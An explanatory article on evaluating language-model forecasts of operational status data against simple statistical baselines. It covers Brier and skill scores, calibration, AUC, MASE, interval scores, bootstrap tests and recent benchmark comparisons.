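# Can language models forecast from an organization's status data better than simple statistical baselines?

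## What is being forecast, from what records, and against which baselines?

Operational forecasting means predicting how an organization's own work will go, such as how many calls will come in next week, whether a project will finish, or how a new staff roster will affect waiting times. These forecasts use status data, the records an organization keeps of the state of its work. Planners have long applied simple statistical methods to these records. Some now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

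Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) collects a return every quarter on each of the state's largest projects. Its annual report (NISTA, 2026) described an Early Warning System, an AI tool that flags projects in danger of falling to the worst rating, red. At the end of March 2026, 34 of the 189 projects in the portfolio were rated red. According to NISTA, the tool has already helped to forecast the health of projects, particularly those its staff do not actively monitor. Measuring how much it helped would require comparing it with a simple baseline on the same records, such as predicting that each project keeps its rating from the previous quarter.

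### The records

Counts over time are the most familiar status data. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), which tests language models as call center managers, uses call logs from two anonymous banks. The logs record when each call arrived, what type it was and how much time staff spent on it, as well as how long callers who hung up had waited. Counting the arrivals in each hour turns a log into a time series with daily and weekly patterns.

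Trackers and registers hold a row for each project, ticket or case, with fixed fields such as status, start date, due date and budget. For example, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2020 to 2021, consolidated data and narratives* (2021) lists the British programme to replace household gas and electricity meters with smart ones. The entry has an amber rating, a start date of 2 December 2009, an approved end date of 30 June 2025 and a whole-life cost of £20.1 billion. Editing a field normally erases its old value unless the organization keeps past versions.

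Written updates are free text that explains the numbers. In the smart-meter entry, the department explains that the end date moved from December 2024 because lockdowns had kept energy suppliers out of people's premises, so the suppliers got six more months. Sometimes the text contradicts the field beside it. For a plant at the Sellafield nuclear site that will repackage nuclear material, the end-date field holds 2 November 2026, the last date the government had approved. In the commentary, the department gives February 2029, from a newer plan still awaiting approval. A method that uses only the fields would miss more than two years of delay that the project's staff had already written down.

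The best reason to expect a language model to help here is probably that written status updates may point to a change before it appears in the numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about news, company filings and reports of disease outbreaks.

### The forecasts

A forecast needs a target, an issue date, and information available before that date. Organizations want four things from status data.

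Some forecasts are of a future number, such as how many calls will arrive between ten and eleven on Tuesday or how many tickets an airline route will sell on each of the next 23 days. The forecast can be a single figure or a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability.

**The probability of an event.** The forecaster needs a yes-or-no question, a date and a rule for settling the question, and the wording of the rule matters a good deal. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked language models whether late-stage cancer trials on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov would run to completion. Of the 2,366 trials, 81.7% did. Only 68 of the 434 stopped trials reported that the treatment was not working, while 122 had trouble recruiting patients, so whether a trial will finish is a different question from whether the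 drug will fail. The register can be used for either question. If only those 68 trials count as failures and the other stopped trials are dropped, the completion rate is 96.6%.

**A completion date** is also a number, but it is harder to work with because projects still running have no finishing date yet. For those projects, we know only that they have lasted at least a certain time. The record also already contains a forecast, the official end date. For a laboratory project at Sellafield, the register lists a baseline end date of 10 July 2028. In its commentary, the department gives a latest forecast four months later and warns that the schedule for later phases is likely to change. Any new forecast has to be judged against the department's.

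**The effect of a planned change.** If a call center moves staff to the evening shift, it can measure how long callers then wait. It can never measure how long the same callers would have waited under the old roster. The effect is the gap between the two:

effect of plan x = E[Y(x) − Y(x₀)]

where Y is an outcome such as the average wait, x₀ is the present way of working and E is the average over the many ways in which the calls might arrive. Only one of the two terms ever happens. Siddiqui and Perera get round this with a simulator that replays the same calls under every plan, so that the difference between two runs comes from the plans alone. For rosters, the answer follows from the queueing model. For an AI voice agent they had to assume what it would do, and drew the share of calls it resolves without staff from a range of 14% to 36%, which they took from a customer survey. Their "true"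 effects are therefore only as good as such assumptions.

### How a language model produces a forecast

The simplest method is direct prompting, which means putting the records into the prompt and asking for a forecast. Fezzi's prompts listed each trial's phase, conditions, treatments, sponsor type, number of patients and other design fields, along with up to 6,000 characters of its eligibility rules. They left out the trial's title and registration number. Each prompt told the model to end its answer with a line containing a whole number from 0 to 100, which a script read as the percentage probability of completion.

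A series of counts can also go into a prompt as text, but language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a tokenizer designed for prose may split two neighbouring numbers differently. Xu and colleagues describe LLMTime, which puts spaces between the digits so that each becomes its own token, and PromptCast, which puts the numbers in sentences. They judge that neither method gives the model an advantage over a strong numerical method.

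In an agent, the model outputs an action, such as searching a document store or running code, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until the model outputs a forecast. In direct prompting, the model runs once and can only answer. An agent can find information missing from the prompt and pass the arithmetic to a specialist forecasting program. Some agents write such a program themselves and can immediately try it on past data. When an agent is tested on past cases, however, it may retrieve a document written after the forecast date that reveals the answer.

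In the remaining arrangement, a statistical method makes the forecast and the language model adjusts it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com and tested it on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route. A numerical model first predicts sales. The agent then looks up holidays, events and earlier years, and edits a copy of the forecast. It can scale or shift a range of dates, or replace the values on particular days, but it cannot change the past sales or the original forecast. The system logs each edit with its reason. For the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent made one edit for the days before the holiday and one for the holiday, both based on the same days of the lunar calendar a year earlier.

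A language model can also turn text, such as a calendar of promotions, into a few structured inputs for a numerical model, which then makes the forecast.

### The baselines

A baseline is a forecast from a simpler method on the same cases. The list below runs roughly from simplest to most demanding.

A **base rate** forecast uses the share of similar past cases in which the event happened as the probability for every new case. It needs only a list of past outcomes and a decision about which cases count as similar. A poor choice of cases can make the forecast inaccurate. Fezzi's base rate for trial completion was 84.2%, from trials that started by 2015, but only 75.4% of the later trials completed.

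The **naive forecast** repeats the last value, so it needs only one observation. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, no method does better on average.

A **seasonal naive forecast** repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so next Wednesday's forecast is last Wednesday's count. It needs one full cycle of data. If a series has both weekly and yearly cycles, the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, suggests following the stronger one or averaging the two forecasts.

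**Exponential smoothing.** The naive forecast jumps with every new value, and a plain average of the whole history hardly moves at all. Exponential smoothing sits between them. It keeps a running level and updates it with each observation:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

With α at 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own updating rate. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) called these the most popular forecasting methods in business and industry.

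**ARIMA** (autoregressive integrated moving average) models the change from one period to the next as a weighted sum of recent changes and recent forecast errors, with weights fitted to the series. Although many exponential smoothing models are special cases of ARIMA, exponential smoothing has regularly beaten it in large forecasting competitions, according to *ARIMA models*, another chapter of the same textbook. Both methods need a modest history. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, fitted them only to series with at least 15 points and at least one full seasonal cycle.

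**Regression or boosted tree on record fields.** A regression multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results. A boosted tree is a sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Fezzi's model had 300 trees and used fields such as the number of patients, the start year and the type of sponsor. Either method needs a table of finished cases with known outcomes, with each field as it stood on the forecast date. Fezzi fitted the model to 1,691 earlier trials. An organization with thirty finished projects has too few for this and is better off with the base rate. Both methods can also forecast a series of counts if the fields are recent values, rolling averages and the day of the week.

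A **time-series foundation model** is a neural network pretrained on many numerical series from different domains, which can forecast a new series without any fitting. Examples are Chronos and TimesFM, which supplied the first-draft forecast at Trip.com. Such a model needs only the history of the series as input, and it usually needs a graphics processor. These models are far smaller than the leading language models. The ones that Jerome and Simon tested have between 2.4 million and 311 million parameters.

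The methods in this list rank differently depending on the dataset and the amount of training data. Jerome and Simon compared foundation models with seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and boosted trees on 30 datasets, giving the four older methods from 2% to 100% of the training data. On 16 datasets, the best foundation model won at every training size. On six, an older method was already ahead with 5% of the data or less, and on the other eight, an older method needed at least 20% to get ahead. Each older method was the best of the four on between six and eleven datasets. The comparison may slightly understate how well exponential smoothing and ARIMA can forecast, since Jerome and Simon fitted them to no more than the latest 200 points.

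Their one firm rule is that the foundation model was the safest choice for series with fewer than 700 training points and a noticeable seasonal pattern, as long as less than a fifth of the history was available. Much status data is this short (three years of weekly ticket counts is about 156 points), so the foundation model, which anyone can download, is a strong baseline for a language model forecasting such counts.

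### Why compare with something so cheap?

The comparison with simple statistical baselines matters because an organization can use them without a language model. If three projects in four finish, a forecaster that gives every project a 75% chance of finishing will look respectable without using any information about individual projects. A buyer needs to know how much adding a language model improves the forecasts, and whether the improvement justifies the cost of running and checking the model.

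Simple forecasts are also harder to beat than they look. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study of several businesses by the forecaster Steve Morlidge in which half of the forecasts in use did no better than repeating the last value. In Fezzi's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked trials clearly better than chance, but its probabilities were further from the outcomes than a constant forecast of the base rate. For numerical forecasters that include a language model, Xu and colleagues report one study in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and a larger re-evaluation which found that the language model made a real contribution. They consider the question open, partly because the studies used different protocols.

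The baseline therefore has to match the claim. For an agent that edits a statistical forecast, the baseline is the unedited forecast. For a completion date, it is the date already in the register, perhaps plus the average slip of earlier projects. For a planned change, it is the forecast that nothing will happen.

A baseline can also be so weak that almost anything beats it. Plain statistical methods don't account for a holiday or a sales campaign unless someone adds that information, so a language model given the calendar will easily beat them on those days. For promotions, the textbook suggests using sales from the last promotion as the forecast for the next. A planner could similarly forecast a public holiday using last year's figures and a calendar, and an agent that adjusts for holidays ought to beat that baseline too.

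## How is added value over a baseline measured?

A forecaster adds value over a baseline when its errors are smaller than the baseline's on the same cases. The formula for measuring error depends on whether the forecast is a probability, a call count or a range of call counts.

### The Brier score

For the probability of a yes-or-no event, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

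Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the forecast probability for case i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts. The original version added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so its scores ran from 0 to 2 and were twice as large as modern ones.

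Suppose 50 project milestones fall due in a quarter and teams meet 35 of them. Teams had met 70% of earlier milestones, so the project office could have used a base rate of 0.70 as its forecast for every milestone. A language model instead reads the project records and gives 40 milestones a probability of 0.9 and the other 10 a probability of 0.3. Teams meet 31 of the first group and 4 of the second.

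| Model's forecast | Outcome | Milestones | Base rate's squared error | Model's squared error | Model's gain per milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | met | 31 | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | missed | 9 | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | met | 4 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | missed | 6 | 0.49 | 0.09 | +0.40 |

The base rate's squared errors add up to 10.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. The model's add up to 10.1, which gives a score of 0.202, better by 0.008.

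The main attraction of the Brier score is that a forecaster does best by stating its honest probability. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show in their design for a public test of AI forecasters. The second term is outside the forecaster's control, and the first is zero only when p equals q. For a milestone with a true chance of 0.8, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.16, and rounding up to certainty raises it to 0.20. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The percentage of correct yes-or-no calls lacks it, because a forecast of 0.51 earns as much credit as one of 0.99.

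The Brier score doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so a wrong forecast about a safety deadline counts the same as an equally wrong one about a newsletter. The score can also mislead when a model misunderstands which probability to report. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, then for the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number of at least 50 on all but one of the questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved yes, but the model's yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" with a number above 50. It was very probably stating confidence in its own answer. If so, a correct "no" at 95 received nearly the worst possible score, and much of the model's poor Brier score of 0.433 comes from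 the answer format.

### The skill score

A Brier score of 0.202 means little until we know what the baseline scored. The skill score puts the two together:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score of 0 means no gain over the baseline, 1 means perfect forecasts, and a negative score means the baseline did better. For the milestones, the skill score is 1 − 0.202/0.21, or 0.038. The same formula works for any error measure that is zero for a perfect forecast. For completion dates, an office can divide the model's average error in days by the average error of the dates already in the register, then subtract the result from 1.

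The usefulness of a skill score depends on its baseline. Siegert warns in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the long-run average is often a poor reference, because a trend or a season may make it easy to beat. He tested forecasts of European summer temperatures using a relative of the Brier score that grades a whole range of possible temperatures. The forecasts scored 0.138 and the long-run average scored 0.215, which gives a skill of 36%. A simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179, which lowers the skill to 23%. The milestone model's skill could easily drop in a similar way against a stronger baseline. If the teams' own red and green flags gave a Brier score of 0.195, the model's skill against them would be about −4%.

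The skill score also depends on where the base rate comes from. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that evaluators usually take it from the test cases. The skill score is then strictly proper only in large samples, so a forecaster could gain a little by reporting probabilities that differ from its actual estimates. Nobody could have known that rate when the forecasts were due, either. In Fezzi's test, the base rate from the earlier trials, 0.842, has a Brier score of 0.193 on the later trials, while the later trials' own completion rate, 0.754, scores 0.185. A model that scored 0.19 would beat the first baseline and lose to the second. The fair baseline is the rate available on the forecast date, although the hindsight rate is a useful stricter check.

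*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) shows that a skill score can be biased in small samples even when the underlying errors are not, because it is a ratio. If two equally good forecasters of a number have independent, normally distributed errors, the skill score comparing their mean squared errors over N cases averages 1 − N/(N − 2), when it should average zero. With 50 cases this is −4.2%, which is larger in magnitude than the milestone model's entire advantage. The bias differs for other scores and other pairs of forecasters, so adding back 4.2% would not be a reliable correction. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two scores, which does not have this bias.

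### Murphy's split: reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. One may barely distinguish between cases, and the other may distinguish between them well but state its probabilities too boldly. In 1973 the forecasting researcher Allan Murphy split the score into three parts that show the difference. Group the cases by the probability that the forecaster gave. Let nₖ be the number of cases in group k, pₖ the forecast for that group, oₖ the share of the group in which the event happened, and o the share among all cases. Then:

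Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed outcome rates, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated cases with different outcome rates, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the Brier score from always forecasting the overall outcome rate.

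Teams met 31 of the 40 milestones that the model put at 0.9, or 77.5%, and 4 of the 10 that it put at 0.3, or 40%. This gives:

reliability = 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.775)² + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.0125 + 0.0020 = 0.0145

resolution = 0.8 × (0.775 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.0045 + 0.0180 = 0.0225

uncertainty = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

and 0.0145 − 0.0225 + 0.21 = 0.202, as before. Four fifths of the resolution comes from the ten milestones that the model marked as doubtful, and most of the reliability error comes from saying 0.9 where 0.775 would have been right.

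Siegert shows that reliability equals the amount by which the score would improve if each forecast matched its group's outcome rate. Replacing 0.9 with 0.775 and 0.3 with 0.4 would give the model a Brier score of 0.1875 and a skill of 10.7%. That skill is an upper limit for recalibration, because it uses the outcomes to correct the forecasts. A recalibration rule has to learn from earlier cases and will usually improve the score less.

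Dividing the split by uncertainty gives another formula for skill against the overall rate, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses to bring out the trade-off:

skill score = (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty

A forecast therefore beats that rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the same condition for a useful forecast. In the milestone example, poor calibration cancels 64% of the resolution. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested language models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later questions, a Claude Opus model had a reliability error of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.034, so poor calibration cancelled about 35% of the resolution.

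Resolution doesn't measure whether forecasts point in the right direction. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a forecaster that is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution, because its forecasts separate the cases perfectly. If the milestone model had swapped its two forecast probabilities, its resolution would still be 0.0225, but its reliability error would be 0.2305 and its Brier score 0.418. Resolution is best read only alongside reliability error, as a measure of what a forecaster could offer after correction.

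The result also depends on how forecasts are grouped. If every forecast is a different number, each group holds one case, so every group's outcome rate is 0 or 1 and the resolution looks perfect. Evaluators normally avoid this by sorting forecasts into a few bands, such as 0.6 to 0.7. Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. With 50 cases, the parts can also change noticeably when the edges of the bands move.

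### AUC

AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the event happened than to a random case in which it did not, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The 35 met and 15 missed milestones form 525 pairs of one met and one missed milestone. The model ranked the met milestone higher in 186 pairs (31 × 6), lower in 36 (4 × 9), and equally in the other 303. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 337.5/525, or 0.64. Random guessing would get 0.5.

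AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting it. If the model had given 0.99 for the first 40 milestones and 0.98 for the other ten, its AUC would still be 0.64, but its Brier score would be 0.292, much worse than the base rate's 0.21. This is how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could rank Fezzi's trials clearly better than chance and still score worse than a constant forecast.

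Some decisions need only a ranking of projects. A director with time to review ten projects needs to know which ten to choose, and AUC is a reasonable measure of that, though it weighs mistakes at the bottom of the list as heavily as mistakes at the top. A finance team setting aside money for late projects needs the probabilities themselves. In either case, an AUC of 0.5 is a weak standard, because every constant forecast gets 0.5, while a rule such as "projects rated red last quarter are the likeliest to slip" may get well above it. The relevant comparison is with that rule's AUC.

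### Errors in numbers and ranges

For a future count, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. It does not allow comparisons between a help desk with 20 tickets a day and a call center with 5,000 calls. Percentage errors do, but dividing by the actual count fails on a day with no tickets. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that the measures in earlier forecasting competitions could become infinite or undefined in common situations. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

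MASE = mean of |forecast − actual| over the test period ÷ mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the past data

Here yₜ is the count in period t. With m = 1, the denominator is the average miss of a naive forecast. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* also gives a seasonal version, in which m is the length of the cycle, such as 7 for daily counts with a weekly pattern. A value below 1 means the forecast's average miss was smaller than the naive method's average miss on the past data.

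MASE divides a model's average error by the seasonal naive forecast's average error on past data, so a value below 1 doesn't prove that the model beat the baseline over the test period. Suppose that over the past year, repeating last week's count was wrong by 20 calls a day on average. If a language model's forecasts for the next month miss by 15, its MASE is 0.75. But if the month was calm and last week's counts missed by only 12, the seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 0.6 and was better. The evaluator therefore has to score the baseline on the same days as the model. Averaging MASE over many series can also mislead, because a queue that hardly ever changes has a tiny denominator, and one modest miss there can outweigh good forecasts elsewhere.

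MASE also penalizes a forecast that is 50 calls too high as much as one that is 50 too low, even if understaffing costs far more than overstaffing. It does not reward a forecaster for knowing which days would be hard to predict.

The obvious check on prediction intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, which should be about 80% for an 80% interval. According to the online tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval*, which uses emergency department data, poorly fitting models tend to give intervals that are too wide, while more complex methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Good coverage doesn't guarantee useful intervals, because a forecaster can get exactly 80% by giving an extremely wide range on four days out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth.

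The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, adds the width to the cost of the misses. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an actual count of y:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero when y is inside the range. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each call by which the count misses the range adds 10 points. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 to 140 calls for Tuesday and another gives 80 to 160. If 130 calls arrive, they score 40 and 80, so the narrower range does better. If 150 arrive, the narrower range misses by 10 and scores 140, while the wider one still scores 80. Averaged over many days, the score is lowest when the range is as narrow as the uncertainty allows. The score does not measure where in the range the count is likely to fall, and because it is in units of calls, the busiest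 line dominates any average over several lines. Dividing by the baseline's interval score, as in a skill score, solves the problem of scale.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

The milestone model beat the base rate by 0.008. That figure would differ in another quarter with another 50 milestones, and the office needs to know by how much.

The first step is to pair the forecasts by taking the difference between the two squared errors on each milestone (the last column of the table) and averaging those differences. Some milestones are hard for any forecaster, and pairing removes much of the variation this causes. The standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is 0.033 with pairing, compared with 0.051 if the office treated the two Brier scores as separate samples.

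In the test by Li and colleagues, comparing two models on the same questions revealed a difference that was unclear from their separate scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). These intervals overlap, but on the 1,501 questions that both models answered, the paired difference was 0.009 in the older model's favor, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017, which just excludes zero. Two Sonnet models differed by 0.004 on 1,152 shared questions, but the interval of −0.004 to 0.011 includes zero, so the result does not show which was better. The comparison is restricted to shared questions because a model that fails to answer the awkward cases would otherwise be averaged over an easier set.

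The intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that uses the observed cases to imitate drawing new samples. For the milestones, it works as follows:

1. Write down the 50 gains from the last column of the table.
2. Draw 50 of them at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some milestones appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the 50 draws.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the 95% interval.

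The result runs from about −0.06 to +0.07. In roughly 40% of the resamples, the model does worse than the base rate.

A different outcome on a single milestone would erase the model's advantage, and this can be checked by hand. If one of the 31 milestones that the model got right had slipped a week past its deadline, the model's gain on it would have been −0.32 instead of +0.08. Both forecasters would then have the same Brier score, 0.218.

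Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a formula for this noise. If the baseline says b, the model says p and the true chance is q, the variance of the gain on one case is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

The noise in the score difference grows with the distance between the model's forecast and the baseline's. For the ten doubtful milestones, where the model forecast 0.3 and the base rate was 0.7, the difference has a variance of 0.154 per milestone if their true chance is 0.4. For the other 40, the variance is 0.028. Averaging the variance over all 50 milestones, dividing by 50 and taking the square root again gives a standard error of 0.033, about four times the gap of 0.008. At this noise level, the office would need about 5,000 milestones for an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of that size.

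Even these figures are optimistic because they assume that the milestones are independent. Ten milestones in one project can all slip because of the same late supplier, and they then provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than ten. Resampling whole projects instead of single milestones gives a more realistic interval, usually a wider one. Calls on neighboring days can also be dependent, so they too are better resampled in groups. Paired tests also work for numerical forecasts. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) shows that MASE, unlike various other measures, fits the standard statistical tests of whether two methods are equally accurate.

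### Rare and very common outcomes

A constant forecast at the true rate o has a Brier score of o(1 − o), which shrinks quickly as the rate approaches 0 or 1. The score is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. If an organization meets 98% of its deadlines, a forecasting tool with a Brier score of 0.03 therefore does worse than always forecasting a 98% chance of meeting the deadline.

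In Fezzi's trials, the completion rate rises from 81.7% to 96.6% if only ineffective treatments count as failures. A constant forecast at the true rate has a Brier score of 0.150 under the original definition of failure and 0.033 under the narrower one. A model with a Brier score of 0.10 would therefore have a skill of 33% under the original definition, but three times the baseline's error under the narrower one.

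In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district, and 96.6% of them were correct. Within two months, the critic G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

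Finley had still found real warning signs, but his yes-or-no format hid them. A tornado came on 28 of the 100 occasions when he predicted one, and on only 23 of the other 2,703. Scored as flat certainties, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.018 for the base rate. Restated as probabilities of 28% and 0.85%, the same forecasts score 0.015, a skill of 14%. This skill is again an upper limit, because the two probabilities were calculated from the outcomes.

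When failures are rare, how well a test can distinguish between forecasters depends more on the number of failures than on the number of cases. With 50 deadlines and a 98% success rate, one deadline will be missed on average, and whichever forecaster happened to give that deadline a lower chance of being met will probably score better.

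## Do language models beat simple methods at extending a series of numbers?

The simplest way to forecast status data with a language model is to put past counts in a prompt and ask for the next ones. Researchers have tried this mostly on public series such as electricity demand and road traffic. The results depend heavily on which baseline the model is compared with and how many values it has to generate.

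### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, showed that a language model could forecast a series without any training on it. Their method, LLMTime, has the model continue a series written out as digits 20 times, then takes the median at each step. With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B, LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three benchmark collections, 29 datasets in all, against methods that included ARIMA and neural networks trained on the series. Gruver and colleagues argued that language models tend to produce simple, repetitive continuations, which suits series with regular cycles. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3. They attributed this to the way GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and to its poorer calibration, which probably came from its training as an assistant.

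A year later, *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested a different design, used by the forecasters Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, which passes a series through GPT-2 or LLaMA and trains other layers on the data. It compared each forecaster with three cut-down versions, one with no language model and two with a single small untrained layer in its place. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, a cut-down version did best in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

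These counts overstate the case a little, because each original was compared with three cut-down versions. If all four versions were equally good, a cut-down one would still come first in 19 or 20 of 26 comparisons. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference, but Time-LLM does seem to have been worse with it. The language model also made Time-LLM much slower to train, taking 3,003 minutes on a weather dataset when the cut-down versions took about two.

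Tan and colleagues left the other parts of each forecaster in place when they removed the language model. Their tests therefore largely avoid a problem Xu and colleagues warn about, that changing the preprocessing or tuning at the same time amounts to comparing two different systems. Tan and colleagues also replaced CALF's pretrained weights with random ones, which erases everything the model learned from text, and then trained it. Of four variants, the one that started from random weights did best in 8 of 16 comparisons and the original CALF in 3.

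The two papers are compatible, since Gruver and colleagues prompted a language model and Tan and colleagues used one as a component. But LLMTime has not done well against newer methods. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 existing forecasting methods and its own agent on 25 datasets. LLMTime had the worst average rank, and its average MASE was 1.67, against 0.99 for the foundation model Chronos. The agent came first with 0.83, but it can look up weather and events, and it can use forecasts from Chronos and three other foundation models.

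### A test on 10,000 hard windows

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger language models on 10,000 windows from 20 public datasets, which cover subjects such as electricity use, road traffic, taxis, cloud servers and restaurants. Each window has a stretch of history and a future of 30 to 900 steps to predict. About two thirds have futures of 30 to 60 steps.

They ran several leading foundation models on every candidate window and kept only the windows where each model's average error was at least 10% of the range of the future values. For example, if the future counts ran from 100 to 200 calls, every model had to miss by at least 10 calls on average. The scores therefore reflect hard cases and probably don't carry over to ordinary weeks. The filter also puts foundation models at a disadvantage, because it removes the windows they handle best.

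To score a method, Liu and colleagues sorted the windows into 78 groups by dataset, sampling frequency and length of forecast. In each group they divided the method's average MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast, then took the geometric mean of the 78 ratios. The seasonal naive forecast therefore scores 1.0, and a lower score means less error on average across the groups, measured on the same windows. Each group counts equally, so a few groups with a single window weigh as much as groups with hundreds.

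| Method | Input | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | history | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four foundation models | history | 0.740–0.765 | 0.795–0.811 | 0.823–0.852 | 0.780–0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | history | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | history | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | history and description of the future | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
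| Claude Opus 4.8 | history and description of the future | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent (GPT-5.6 Sol with tools) | history and description of the future | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

Given only the history, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 5% less error than the seasonal naive forecast, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 11% more. The four foundation models (Chronos-2, Toto-2, Moirai-2 and TimesFM-3) had 20% to 22% less. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was about a fifth higher than theirs, even though the filter put them at a disadvantage.

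Both language models beat the seasonal naive baseline on short forecasts and lost to it on longer ones. Short forecasts matter most for many operational uses, since a daily forecast for the next month has about 30 values. An hourly forecast for the next three weeks has 504, and both models lost to the baseline at about that length. The models answered in a single call, at medium reasoning effort and without tools, so these scores may understate what they can do.

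### How much would knowing the future help?

In another version of the test, Liu and colleagues added a description of the future to the prompt. It gave the trend, main cycle, and lowest and highest values for the whole forecast period, and listed local changes, such as a spike or a lasting jump to a new level, with the start, end and size of each. With this description, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.953 to 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.109 to 0.781.

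No organization could have such a description on the forecast date, because AI agents wrote it while they could see the actual future values. They looked for local changes where the foundation models' average forecast had been most wrong, and a program then calculated the sizes and the overall range from the real outcomes. The gain is best read as an upper bound on what these models could get from a real briefing of the same kind, which would be vaguer and sometimes wrong. Comparing 0.565 with the foundation models' scores of about 0.78 is also unfair, because the foundation models had only the history.

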